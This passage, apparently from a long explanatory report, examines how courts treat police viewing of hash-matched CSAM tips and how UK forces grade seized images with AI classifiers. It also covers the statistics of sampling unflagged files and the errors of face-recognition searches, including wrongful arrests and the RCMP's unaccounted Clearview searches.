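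Raggi had rejected a similar argument in *Maher*. Google's terms stated only that it "may" review content, and added "please don't assume that we do". She compared Google to a hotel, whose guests keep their privacy from the police even though cleaners come into their rooms. Easterbrook thought the word "may" made no difference, because someone who tells the police "You may search my house" has consented even if they never do. He also thought that courts on the other side were wrong to ask whether the terms had extinguished all privacy, since a driver can let an officer look in the boot and still keep it private from the neighbours.

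A customer who lets Dropbox inspect files and disclose what it finds hasn't obviously agreed that police may be the first to open them, though Easterbrook is right that limited consent can still count. His approach would also apply whether the company had flagged the file with an exact hash or with a classifier that has a high error rate, because consent doesn't depend on accuracy.

Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court made this position harder to defend. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned location data that police had obtained from Google about phones near a crime. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, quotes the Court's statement that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Fidell and Hardwicke, who are among Blocker's lawyers, argue that accepting terms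 of service is one of those ordinary things.

*Chatrie* didn't concern CSAM or hash matching, and judges disagree about how broadly it applies. In a separate opinion in *Johnson*, Judge Raymond Randolph argued that *Chatrie* doesn't help someone who stores CSAM on Google. A phone generates location data automatically, he reasoned, whereas CSAM is in an account because the user put it there. He also compared Google's software to a sniffer dog and noted that Google had warned its customers about the scanning.

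This reasoning holds only if the flag is right. An unopened file may be a picture that a phone backed up automatically, like the ones the father in San Francisco took for a doctor. Raggi had also answered the comparison with dogs by noting that police have generally needed a warrant to open a closed container after a dog signals that it holds drugs.

Even a broad reading of *Chatrie* would leave the private search doctrine in place. In *Brillhart*, decided ten days after *Chatrie*, Judge Newsom called it a close question whether the defendant had a reasonable expectation of privacy. He did not need to answer it, because he held that Google's hash match made a warrant unnecessary either way.

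### The two petitions to the Supreme Court

Michael Gasper and Adam Blocker have both asked the Supreme Court to review their cases. Gasper's *Petition* (Riedel and Owens, 2026) asks whether people have a protected expectation of privacy in what they upload from a phone. It also raises the issue of viewing a file without a warrant when only a computer had scanned it. Wisconsin's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that the state court addressed only the private search doctrine, and did so before the case had finished. The Supreme Court often prefers to wait for a final judgment.

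Wisconsin at first chose not to respond to the petition in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026), but the Supreme Court asked it in May to do so. That request suggests that at least one justice wanted to look more closely at the case. As of early September, the docket listed the petition for the justices' private conference on 28 September.

Blocker's petition came later, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave his lawyers until 2 October to file it, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Blocker v. United States* (2026). They want the Court to rule on terms of service, or at least to cancel the judgment and have the Chicago court reconsider the case in light of *Chatrie*. The second option could remove Easterbrook's ruling without the Court deciding anything about hashes. If the Court hears neither case, the circuits will remain divided, because refusing to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower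 court's decision.

### When the evidence survives anyway

An unlawful search often does not change the verdict. Under the good-faith exception, judges admit the evidence if the officer reasonably believed the search was lawful, because excluding it would do little to deter misconduct. Maher's conviction stood for this reason. When the investigator opened Maher's file in 2020, the Fifth Circuit was the only appeals court that had considered the question, and it had said no warrant was necessary. No appeals court disagreed until a year later.

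The good-faith exception becomes less useful as the law becomes clearer. An officer in New York who now opens an unviewed file without a warrant will find it hard to argue that the law was unclear, because *Maher* settled the rule there.

Judges also apply the good-faith exception differently. In January 2021, a Wisconsin agent opened images from Peter Braun that Microsoft and Google had reported after hash matches. By then, two appeals courts had allowed such viewing and none had forbidden it. A federal trial judge still refused to apply the exception, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). The judge excluded the evidence and released Braun while the government appealed. Four months after that ruling, a state court in *Gasper* approved much the same conduct by the same state agency, so the legality of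 a Wisconsin officer's search could depend on whether the case went to federal or state court.

The court in *Lowers* allowed the evidence on different grounds. The tip led police to a family's home in Virginia and then to the family's son in North Carolina, who agreed to an interview and let officers search his phone. The court held that the original violation was too remote from that evidence to justify excluding it.

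### Asking for a warrant regardless

Because courts are divided, police are safest requesting a warrant even where they may not need one. Raggi thought a hash match gives strong probable cause to open the file, so a judge should readily grant the warrant.

*Johnson* shows that applying for a warrant can protect the evidence even if the judge refuses to issue one. Google had sent 19 tips about roughly 220 files, and Detective Thomas Sullivan had already opened three or four of them when a prosecutor told him to apply for a warrant. His application disclosed that he had looked but did not use anything he had seen. The magistrate judge agreed that he had probable cause but refused to sign, saying that no warrant was necessary. Sullivan then opened the rest. Pan upheld the conviction because Sullivan had sought the warrant independently of his first look and had relied in good faith on the magistrate's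 answer.

Officers should also tell the judge how the company flagged the file. The applications in *Maher* said that Google had reported child pornography but didn't mention that no one at Google had looked at the file. Raggi considered the omission harmless because disclosing the hash match would only have strengthened the request. If a classifier had flagged the file instead, the judge could not have known from the same wording that the evidence was much weaker. Some classifier flags may be too unreliable to justify any warrant.

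Getting a warrant delays an investigation, possibly by weeks. If each warrant took an hour of paperwork, a detective with 2,000 tips a year would spend the whole working year on it. Sometimes the file turns out to be a meme. In New Mexico, where most of Meta's tips required a warrant, the paperwork must take up time that officers could spend on other children.

In a single case, however, the warrant may account for little of the delay. Google reported Maher's image one day after he uploaded it. NCMEC took another 48 days to send it to the state police, and the investigator applied to search his accounts 127 days after that. She never sought a warrant to open the image, so none of the delay came from that step. In *Braun*, the application to search the house came about six months after the tips. Police can also act without a warrant in an emergency, for example if a tip suggests that someone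 is abusing a child at that moment.

The judge who wrote the *Gasper* majority opinion raised a subtler objection in a separate opinion. If police have enough evidence for a warrant to open one video, they probably have enough to search the whole account, the home and every device in it, and they may ask to search them all at once. Letting an officer glance at the video first could therefore protect privacy better than requiring a warrant to open it.

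LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026) reproduces the August ruling in which the Chicago appeals court restored the evidence. The government didn't defend the agent's viewing of the images and conceded that a tip alone can't justify searching a home. The court disregarded everything the agent had seen but found that three other facts were enough for the warrant: the companies' reliability, a file name that suggested a mother abusing her son, and a 2015 report that Braun had been chatting online with very young girls.

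By that reasoning, a judge could lawfully authorise a search of a family's home before anyone had opened the picture that prompted it. A rule that police need a warrant to view a file doesn't require them to view it. An officer who wants to avoid both an unlawful search and a mistaken raid can apply for a narrow warrant to open the reported file, then view it before deciding whether to seek a warrant for the home.

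## Checking AI grading of images on seized devices

Police who search a suspect's home usually seize far more images than the tip contained. British officers recovered an average of 11 storage devices per warrant in these cases, each typically holding thousands of legal and illegal images, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Better Case Management (BCM) Newsletter* (2016). Officers use software to find the illegal images and to suggest how severe each one is.

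### From the seized device to the prosecutor

Forensic staff first copy each device and work on the copy to avoid altering the evidence. As Sanna, Regano and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024), a physical copy reproduces every bit, including deleted files and hidden partitions. A logical copy contains only the files the operating system can easily reach, so a deleted image may be missing from the copy before any other software runs.

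Officers then compare the files' hashes with those in the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), the UK's national collection of CSAM. CAID opened in December 2014 and held 13 million images by 2019. *The fight against child sexual abuse*, an article in the police magazine Science & Technology in Policing, later gave a figure of over 30 million files. Forensic software can also filter out files known to be harmless, such as operating system icons.

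A classifier can sort the remaining images. The British company Roke supplies one made for CAID, which was trained on CAID's own images. It sorts pictures into three grades of CSAM, legal adult pornography, harmless material and "indicative". According to Roke's *Vigil AI* (2025), officers most often use it to remove the harmless pictures and the adult pornography, and then to put the most severe remaining images first.

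A trained officer then confirms or changes each suggested grade. Sussex Police's *Viewing Digital Material of an Indecent Nature Policy* (2026) allows only people who have completed a national grading course to do this. It recommends that they spend no more than half a shift on it, and requires the force's online child abuse team to have psychological screening every six months. An officer who unexpectedly finds an indecent image on a device must stop, and viewing can resume only under these conditions.

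While grading new images, officers also look for signs that the suspect abused the child or is close to whoever made the picture. Roke describes a 2023 case in which the classifier picked out an undiscovered image that led directly to the victim's identification.

The prosecutor receives a short forensic report instead of the images. Under the CPS's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, the report gives the number of CAID images in each category and describes three examples from each. The descriptions include the child's apparent age, any visible pain and whether the child seems drugged. Prosecutors decide on charges from these descriptions and look at the images only if strictly necessary.

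### Grades inherited from the database

Officers don't have to confirm every grade. Once three UK forces have separately given an image the same grade, CAID treats that grade as "trusted". If the image turns up on another device, officers don't have to grade it or look at it again. Roke's statement that trained officers manually verify all images can therefore apply only to the images its classifier grades.

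The grade has a large effect on the sentence. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal and sadism, category B covers other sexual activity, and category C covers any other indecent image, such as sexual posing. According to the law firm JD Spicer Zeb Solicitors, the starting point for possession is a year in custody for category A images (the range is 26 weeks to three years), 26 weeks for category B and a community order for category C. The most serious category normally determines the starting point, so wrongly moving one picture from B to A could double the starting point if the defendant had no other category A images. The same mistake would hardly matter in a collection with 300 genuine category A images.

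Three matching grades protect well against careless slips but less well against a misjudgment that many officers would share. Suppose each officer has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a particular category B image in A. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the first three officers all do so is one in 8,000. If the image is so ambiguous that half of all officers would put it in A, the chance is one in eight. Mistakes are less independent if the second and third officers can see the earlier grades, and neither the CPS guidance nor the judges' newsletter addresses this.

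If a trusted grade is wrong, the error could pass through many cases unnoticed. The officer doesn't open the image, the prosecutor reads a description, and the Court of Appeal has held that the sentencing judge shouldn't need to look either if the image is properly graded. The defendant can still dispute a grade and have the images made available to the court, but may view them only in the company of lawyers, and few people accused of possessing CSAM will want to argue about its severity.

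Some defence lawyers challenge grades. BSQ's *Understanding the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) & Grading* describes errors as "not uncommon" and says the firm has successfully contested police grades in many cases. BSQ sells this service of challenging grades and gives no error rate, so its account shows only that some challenges succeed. Police could measure the rate by having trained officers regrade a random sample of trusted images without seeing the existing grades. The officers would have to view more abuse, but a few hundred images would be enough to show whether errors were common.

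Some of CAID's labels come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets CSAM taken down. It has 11 graders and five quality-assurance staff who assess CAID images, and by the end of 2024 they had graded and hashed almost 2.9 million. They also record the type of abuse and the victim's age, which they can only estimate, so that the hashes are useful in countries with different laws.

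### How much faster grading has become

The Home Office's 2019 estimates were 200 images an hour by hand and up to 2,000 with the classifier. Another comparison gives 18 images a minute by hand and 200 with software, or 1,080 and 12,000 an hour. Both imply that software makes grading about ten times faster, but the manual rates differ too much to be for the same task. An officer might manage 18 images a minute when separating CSAM from holiday photographs, but would probably need longer to choose between categories A and B.

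Officers' own reports suggest a smaller gain. Roke says officers save 50% to 80% of their time on cases where they use the classifier, which makes them two to five times as fast. Matching images against CAID also saves time, because officers don't have to grade known images again. Police quoted by the Home Office said this cut their review of a case with 10,000 images from up to three days to an hour, but that figure isn't evidence about the classifier.

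The classifier itself rarely slows officers down. According to Roke's datasheet *Vigil AI CAID Classifier* (2025), it can process up to 1.44 million images an hour with a suitable graphics processor. An officer checking 2,000 an hour would need 720 hours to check that many. At the manual rate, an officer who follows the Sussex recommendation and grades for four hours a day would grade 800 images a day, so 10,000 new ones would take more than 12 working days.

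None of these figures includes the share of suggested grades that officers changed. An officer who accepted every suggestion without looking would be the fastest, so a force can't tell from speed alone whether its officers are checking the grades.

### What has been published about accuracy

Roke describes the classifier as highly accurate, but its datasheet has "Please contact for details" in place of an accuracy figure. Police need more than one figure, because they need to know how many illegal images the classifier misses, how many innocent ones it flags, and how often it puts an illegal image in the wrong category.

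The police and the Home Office may know more. They evaluate new tools at a London laboratory hosted by the Metropolitan Police, according to the privacy notice *Online child sexual abuse and exploitation (OCSAE) innovation lab* (Harrison, 2023). Staff test each product on a selection of CAID images and on legal pictures, including purchased adult pornography, then write a report for the supplier, police forces and the Home Office. The notice doesn't list defence lawyers or outside researchers as recipients.

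Such a test could make a classifier look more accurate than it would be in a real case. If a company trains a classifier on CAID images and the lab tests it on other pictures from the same series, it may do better than it would on pictures of a child who does not appear in earlier images. The result also depends on which legal pictures the test includes. A classifier could distinguish CSAM from adult pornography very well and still flag many parents' photographs of their children in the bath.

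Independent evidence comes from tests of other products. Sanna and colleagues tested Magnet AI, part of a widely used forensic program, on 200 pictures, 50 each of real pornography, adult performers who looked like teenagers, sexual manga, and clothes with naked bodies printed on them. The tool recognised nudity on people with different skin tones but missed some clear examples, and the researchers saw no relevant difference between the pictures it missed and those it caught. It also flagged clothes that a person would easily recognise as clothes. A free program that looks for specific body parts identified the same pictures correctly.

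The researchers also wrote three chats of more than 100 messages each, about sex, drugs and weapons, and examined the phone with the same software. The software's chat feature, which is meant to find sexual conversations and grooming, flagged none of the messages, not even the explicit ones. The picture feature labelled some grapes as drugs.

The study was small, with only 50 pictures per group, and didn't include the CAID classifier. It also used no CSAM, so it can't show how well Magnet AI detects CSAM. Its most useful finding for reviewers is that the missed pictures looked much like the others. If that is also true of CSAM classifiers, officers can't simply learn which kinds of picture the software tends to miss and check those. Offenders might also cause misses deliberately. Sanna and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which slightly altered images evaded a commercial forensic tool.

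### What is in use and what is being tested

British forces already use the CAID classifier. The Home Office listed it among CAID's tools in May 2024, and Roke said in July 2025 that the Home Office had deployed it in 40 UK forces. The police magazine describes the classifier as still to be phased in, but its source is the Home Office's 2019 announcement, so the article is probably out of date on this point.

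London's plans are at an earlier stage. The Metropolitan Police said in *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims* that it was exploring AI for grading and triage, talking to several companies and testing how the technology might work. Police Professional's *MPS explores use of AI to quickly identify CSA victims* (2026) dates the announcement to 13 April. The force mainly wants to flag images that may show unknown victims, and specialist officers would remain responsible for decisions. It handles more than 12% of the country's online child sexual abuse cases.

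It is odd that the force was still exploring this in 2026. It had helped to pilot the CAID tools seven years earlier, according to Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* (2019). The announcement doesn't mention the CAID classifier or explain what a new product would add to it.

PoliceAI, the national centre that opened in June 2026, also has a grading project. NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), the police chiefs' launch announcement, lists technology to identify and categorise CSAM among the projects "already underway". It gives trial and national rollout dates for a tool that prepares case files, but neither for the grading technology. Image grading is not on Science & Technology in Policing's list of the centre's first-year priorities.

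| Tool | Status | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching against CAID | In use in all UK forces | Nobody views the image again if its grade is trusted |
| CAID classifier | In use in 40 UK forces by July 2025, according to Roke | A trained officer |
| Metropolitan Police grading and triage | Being tested in April 2026 | Specialist officers, under the plan |
| PoliceAI grading project | Under way in June 2026, with no published rollout date | Officers, under PoliceAI's general safeguards |
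| Detectors of AI-generated images | In a national pilot by May 2025 | An investigator |

No British police force has announced that it will accept an AI grade without an officer checking it. The Home Office had earlier talked with judges about machine grading, but Harrison wrote in 2023 that there were no plans for fully automated decisions on CAID.

### When the software gets an age wrong

Sometimes the only difference between legal adult pornography and CSAM is the age of the person pictured. A classifier that separates the two is therefore estimating age, even if it never outputs one.

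The classifier can mistake adults for children or children for adults, but officers are much more likely to notice the first mistake. If it takes a young-looking adult for a child, the picture goes to an officer, who can reject it. If it takes a 16-year-old for an adult, the software removes the picture along with the legal pornography that officers have asked it to filter out. A force that wants to find such victims has to check the pictures classed as adult pornography separately, and the most useful ones to check are those the classifier only narrowly judged to show adults.

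A reviewer who looks at the image may still be unable to tell whether it shows a child, because people also struggle to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. In England and Wales a child is anyone under 18, and the jury decides whether the person shown was a child. Courts don't admit expert evidence on that question, so a prosecutor probably couldn't rely on a classifier's score.

CPS guidance suggests leaving the person's age undecided in borderline pictures if the suspect has many others that are clearly illegal. This is fair to the defendant and usually makes little difference to the sentence. But it doesn't help the teenager in the borderline picture, whom officers may still need to identify. Identifying the person is also the best way to settle the age, as happened when a defence colleague recognised the adult performer. Until then, an officer who can't tell should record the age as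 uncertain instead of copying the software's answer.

### Telling AI-generated images from real ones

Under CPS guidance, British law treats an AI-generated image like a photograph if it would look like one when printed. An officer who mistakes a realistic fake for a real picture will usually still give it the right grade, and the prosecutor can bring the same charge. Whether an image is real or AI-generated can matter more in an American case. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses how the two countries' laws have diverged and what this means for investigators.

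In Britain, the main harm from mistaking a fake picture for a real one is wasted time, since officers may search for a child who doesn't exist. Mistaking a real picture for a fake is more dangerous, because officers may stop looking for a child who is still being abused. Offenders can encourage this mistake by using software to make a real photograph look artificial.

AI-generated abuse images are becoming more common. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These numbers are small beside CAID's 30 million files, but they cover only images the IWF found, not those on seized devices.

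Detection software doesn't yet reliably separate real images from generated ones. *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* (Rackham, 2025), an article for the College of Policing, describes a national pilot that tested several detectors on closed cases, with mixed results. Investigators still examine details such as the placement of shadows. They can also read the data that a camera or program stores in a file, but this is of limited use if the suspect has only a later copy.

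An image correctly labelled as artificial can still lead police to a real child, as the case Rackham describes shows. Hugh Nelson, from Bolton, used 3D modelling software with an AI face-transfer function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. His customers, mostly the children's fathers, uncles, family friends and neighbours, sent him holiday and school photographs. Many of the results looked like cartoons. If a detector had labelled them as artificial, an officer might have given them low priority, although each could lead to a real child and to an adult near that child who wanted the abuse images.

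The origin of Nelson's images also determined their legal category. Cartoon-like images normally count as "prohibited images", a less serious offence than indecent photographs. But the law treats an image derived from a photograph as a photograph, so police and prosecutors agreed to look for evidence of a source picture. They found it in files, in the software's code and above all in Nelson's chats, so a classifier that analysed only the pictures could not have made the distinction. They classed 1,807 images he had made and 119 he had distributed as indecent photographs. Another 1,391 remained prohibited images because police couldn't trace them to a photograph.

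### Sampling the files that nobody opened

A random sample of the unflagged files can show how many illegal ones the classifier might have missed. If *p* is the share of unflagged files that are illegal, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains none is about

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an officer opens *n* randomly chosen files and finds nothing illegal, the true rate of illegal files in the full set is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because, at a rate of 3/*n*, the chance of finding none in the sample is only about 5%. A clean sample of 300 gives an upper limit of 1%, and a clean sample of 3,000 gives 0.1%.

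Even a limit of 0.1% allows for many illegal files on a large drive. Suppose a seized drive contains a million files, the classifier flags 10,940, and 50 illegal files remain among the other 989,060. A random sample of 3,000 of the unflagged files will contain none of the 50 about 86% of the time. If it contains none, the officer will have spent 15 hours looking, and the result will still be compatible with as many as 989 illegal files. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50, the officer would have to open about 57,500 files.

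The table compares this drive with the smaller seized device described earlier. The times assume 200 images an hour.

| Unflagged files | Illegal files among them | Random sample | Officer's time | Chance of finding none | Most illegal files a clean sample allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,020 | 100 | 300 | 1.5 hours | about 2% | about 80 |
| 989,060 | 50 | 3,000 | 15 hours | about 86% | about 989 |
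| 989,060 | 50 | 57,500 | about 288 hours | about 5% | about 52 |

The calculation assumes that the officer recognises every illegal file in the sample. If tired officers miss one in ten of those files, the upper limit rises by about a ninth.

An officer can find more by starting with the files that scored just below the classifier's threshold. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed files are among the 20,000 with the highest scores in the unflagged pile. A random sample of 3,000 from those 20,000 would include at least one illegal file about 99.8% of the time. It would miss the other ten, which may have scored very low because they show something the classifier never learned to recognise. A sensible check would therefore combine a large sample from just below the threshold with a smaller one from the whole pile. If either contained an illegal file, the officer should also open the folder it came from,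 since people tend to store related pictures together.

The same arithmetic applies to the quick scans that police run on devices before a full examination. The triage tool announced in 2019 hashes a statistical sample of small blocks from a drive instead of whole files. Police Professional reported that it could process a one-terabyte drive in about 30 minutes instead of up to 24 hours. If known CSAM takes up 100 megabytes of such a drive, about 1 block in 10,000 belongs to it, and a random sample of 30,000 blocks has about a 95% chance of including one. A single 100-kilobyte picture takes up one ten-millionth of the drive, so the same sample would almost certainly miss it. Such sampling is likely to find large collections, but a clean result doesn't show that the drive contains no CSAM.

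According to the CPS guidance, triage may also miss a device containing only "first-generation images of contact abuse", meaning pictures that an abuser took and nobody has yet added to a database. The owner of such a device could be more dangerous than someone with thousands of old downloads.

This is a particular concern in the shorter procedure for suspects whom police consider low-risk. Prosecutors needn't ask for more images before charging once officers have graded at least 250 in category A, or 1,000 in total if there are none in category A. That makes sense for sentencing, because more images would seldom change the sentence. Officers are supposed to keep looking through the images to identify victims after the charging decision, but by then they have less pressure to finish and other devices to examine.

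The guidance also requires the officer to explain to the court, in a statement, what police didn't examine and how they carried out any "dip checks" of the remaining files. It sets no minimum sample size. A statement that officers dip-checked the rest and found nothing is almost meaningless unless it also gives the number of files remaining, how many of them officers opened and how they chose those files. With that information, a judge or defence expert could estimate how many illegal files might remain.

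## Checking a face match or an account match before naming someone

After grading an image, officers may still not know who the child is, who the abuser is or who uploaded it. A face search can suggest a name for someone in the picture, and an internet provider's records can suggest one for the uploader. Either name may belong to someone who was not involved.

### What a face search returns

The investigator starts with a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person, such as a frame from a video. The software converts the face into a set of numbers called a template, compares it with the template of every photograph in a collection (the gallery) and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring photographs in order. The list can contain dozens or hundreds of faces, and the right one may be far down the list.

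At most one person on the candidate list is the person in the probe image, and if that person isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest, explains that a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the right person. The score measures only how close two templates are, and some programs show it as a number up to 1,000 instead of a percentage.

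A larger gallery contains more lookalikes. Suppose one stranger in a million resembles the person in the probe image closely enough to get a high score. A gallery of 10,000 strangers has about a 1% chance of containing even one. FACES, a police database in Florida, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so at the same rate it would contain about 40. Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from websites and lets police search them, had more than three billion by 2021, enough for about 3,000. (This treats each photograph as a different person.)

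As the gallery grows, the lookalikes at the top of the list also become more convincing. The closest match among 10,000 strangers is roughly a one-in-10,000 resemblance, while the closest among 38.5 million is roughly one in 38.5 million. Police have good reason to want a large gallery, because it is more likely to include the person they are looking for. But if that person isn't in it, an officer comparing the faces by eye will find the wrong candidate harder to reject.

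Poor probe images make this worse. A blurred, shadowed or turned-away face gives the software less to work with, so more strangers fit it.

### What should happen before an arrest

The usual safeguards are a trained examiner, a second examiner, independent evidence and a record of the search. The trained examiner decides whether the probe image is good enough to search, then compares the faces in detail and may reject every candidate the search returns.

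The second examiner should make the same comparison without knowing what the first decided. The EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm most such matches. According to the ACLU of Florida, even professional examiners have made errors about 30% of the time on simulated tasks. A second opinion is therefore useful, but it can also be wrong, because a close lookalike can fool both examiners.

An examiner cannot tell from a face where the candidate was on the day of the offence, so someone has to look for other evidence. Draft guidance in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) would have officers review a match before they decide to detain, investigate or charge anyone. This is stricter than a rule about arrests because it also covers investigations, which can themselves harm an innocent person.

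A useful record includes the probe image, any edits to it, the gallery, the full list of candidates with their scores, and each examiner's decision. Without the list, a defence lawyer can't find out whether the software ranked someone else higher than the accused. The ACLU of Florida cites the 2015 case of Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 crack cocaine deal. The face recognition system, FACES, had given the match a low confidence rating, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and described him as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but couldn't get enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

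### How "lead only" policies fail

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. The sheriff's office searched FACES for the local police, using the restaurant's security footage. One of the candidates was Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The police report listed him as a 93% match. Officers arrested Dillon in August 2024 for luring or enticing a child, and prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

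The local police already had a policy that treated FACES results as "strictly investigative leads" and required the force to make its own identification. The investigator sought confirmation by putting Dillon's photograph in a line-up for a witness, but Dillon's lawyers say this witness hadn't seen the crime. They also allege that the application for an arrest warrant left out several facts in his favour: the suspect was a regular customer at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home, the footage was poor, Dillon had denied ever visiting the town, and a search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of his vehicles in the county around that time. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but the policy's wording is a matter of record.

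A photo line-up is a poor check on a face match. The software picked the candidate because he looks like the offender. Police then choose photographs of other people who look like the candidate, so he is likely to resemble the offender more than they do. A witness may therefore pick him because of the same resemblance, even if the match is wrong.

Good corroboration is evidence that police would be unlikely to find if the candidate were merely a lookalike. The figures in this table are illustrative, including the assumption that 5% of the candidates an officer pursues are the right person.

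| What police learn next | Chance of this if he is the offender | Chance of this if he is a lookalike who lives far away | Chance that he is the offender, given this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness picks him from a line-up | 70% | 50% | about 7% |
| Cameras recorded his car in the town that day | 50% | 0.1% | about 96% |
| Cameras recorded no trace of his car | 50% | 99.9% | about 3% |

The line-up barely changes the odds that the match is correct, although it may feel like confirmation to the officer. The camera search can change those odds a great deal. If it finds nothing, that is a reason for doubt, and the judge should hear about it.

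The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. The count is small compared with the more than 8,000 searches a month on FACES alone, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it includes only cases that became public.

Most of the cases that illustrate this problem did not involve child abuse. Dillon's case concerned an attempt to lure a child, but not CSAM. The Jacksonville sheriff's office held Jalil Richardson for nearly three months as a suspect in a car theft. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. Her case didn't involve child abuse either. The same mistake could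 easily occur in a child-abuse investigation, where officers may feel more pressure to act quickly and a false accusation is especially damaging. Dillon says people still approach him about the charge and that he no longer feels comfortable being friendly to children.

A November 2026 ruling in another case, about cheque fraud, could matter to child-abuse investigators. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge refused to dismiss Osorio's claim against the detective and did not grant the detective immunity at this stage. The detective can still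 contest the facts. Osorio says in his complaint that the Florence police, too, had a policy of treating face matches only as leads.

These policies fail partly because they forbid officers to rely solely on the match without specifying what else they need. The ACLU of Florida points out that the Jacksonville Beach policy has no rules on the quality of probe images, the evidence needed before a line-up or a warrant, what to tell the judge, or who should supervise. An officer with a match and a line-up could believe he had followed the policy. Detroit and Indiana have a more useful rule, which bars an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. If officers had obeyed it, this rule would have blocked the most common route to the known wrongful arrests.

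### When police are looking for the child

Police also search for matches to the faces of children in abuse images. A missed match can leave a child with an abuser, and a false match doesn't immediately make anyone a suspect, so investigators have good reason to examine more candidates, including some with low scores, than they would when looking for an offender. They can often check a candidate discreetly, for example by comparing the room in the abuse image with photographs the family has posted online.

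Before police approach a family about a child they think they have identified in a picture, they should want evidence as strong as they would need to name a suspect. If the abuse seems to have happened at home, naming the child puts everyone who lives there under suspicion. If the match is wrong, police could question a child needlessly and falsely accuse the parents, while the child in the picture remains unidentified.

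The best-known results come from Operation Renewed Hope, a series of exercises in which Homeland Security Investigations, part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), worked with foreign police to identify victims. Officials told NBC News that face recognition and AI had produced new leads in cases with images that were many years old, according to Click2Houston's *311 child victims of sexual exploitation identified in cold cases* (2023). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) didn't disclose which tool it used, but ID Tech's *DHS Using AI Tools to Find Clues in Child Abuse Cold Cases* (2023) cites a Forbes report that pointed to Clearview.

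ICE's *HSI, partners launch first US-based international victim identification surge* (2023) announced 311 "probable identifications" from the first exercise, including only 14 "positive contacts". ICE reported positive identifications from the next two exercises in *HSI, partners conduct US-based international victim identification surge* and a further announcement (2025).

| Exercise | What the agency reported |
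|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 311 probable identifications, including 14 positive contacts; several children rescued from active abuse |
| February–March 2024 | 19 children positively identified, 8 of them rescued from active abuse |
| February–March 2025 | 36 children positively identified; more than 380 leads on others |
| Update later in 2025 | More than 150 further children positively identified |

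The update counted more than 450 identified children. The positive contacts and positive identifications in the table add up to only about 220, so the total must include many children the agency initially called "probable", though agents may have confirmed some of them later. The total also doesn't show how many children police found through face recognition rather than through a school badge or a conversation with foreign colleagues.

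European results also show how much work remains after software produces a lead. Europol, the EU's police agency, holds victim identification taskforces twice a year and uses software to sort and prioritise the images. The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed* reports that the 2026 taskforce identified 12 children and sent 204 leads to national police. Since 2014, the taskforces have produced 3,484 intelligence packages, and the national investigations that followed have identified 1,190 victims, an average of about one for every three packages, and caught 330 offenders.

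### Searches that police couldn't account for

Police in Canada and Australia used Clearview in child-abuse investigations, and regulators in both countries later found that the forces couldn't explain what they had done with it.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police began using Clearview in October 2019. In January 2020 it wrongly told the privacy commissioner that it wasn't using the service. The next month, after someone reportedly stole Clearview's client list, the force admitted using it and said it did so mainly to find and rescue abused children. It reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects on the run and 45 to test the tool on staff, volunteers or objects.

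Clearview's records showed 521 searches from RCMP accounts. Of these, 33 (about 6%) came from accounts labelled for victim identification, and the commissioner found that the force hadn't accounted for about 85% of the total. The RCMP, which had counted 78 "uses", replied that one use could involve several searches, because specialists tried pictures of the same child at different ages or in different lighting. That is plausible for the victim identification accounts, which averaged fewer than two searches for each of their 19 uses, but the 488 searches from other accounts averaged more than eight for each of 59 uses. The commissioner accepted that the two counts might be compatible but didn't consider that a proper explanation.

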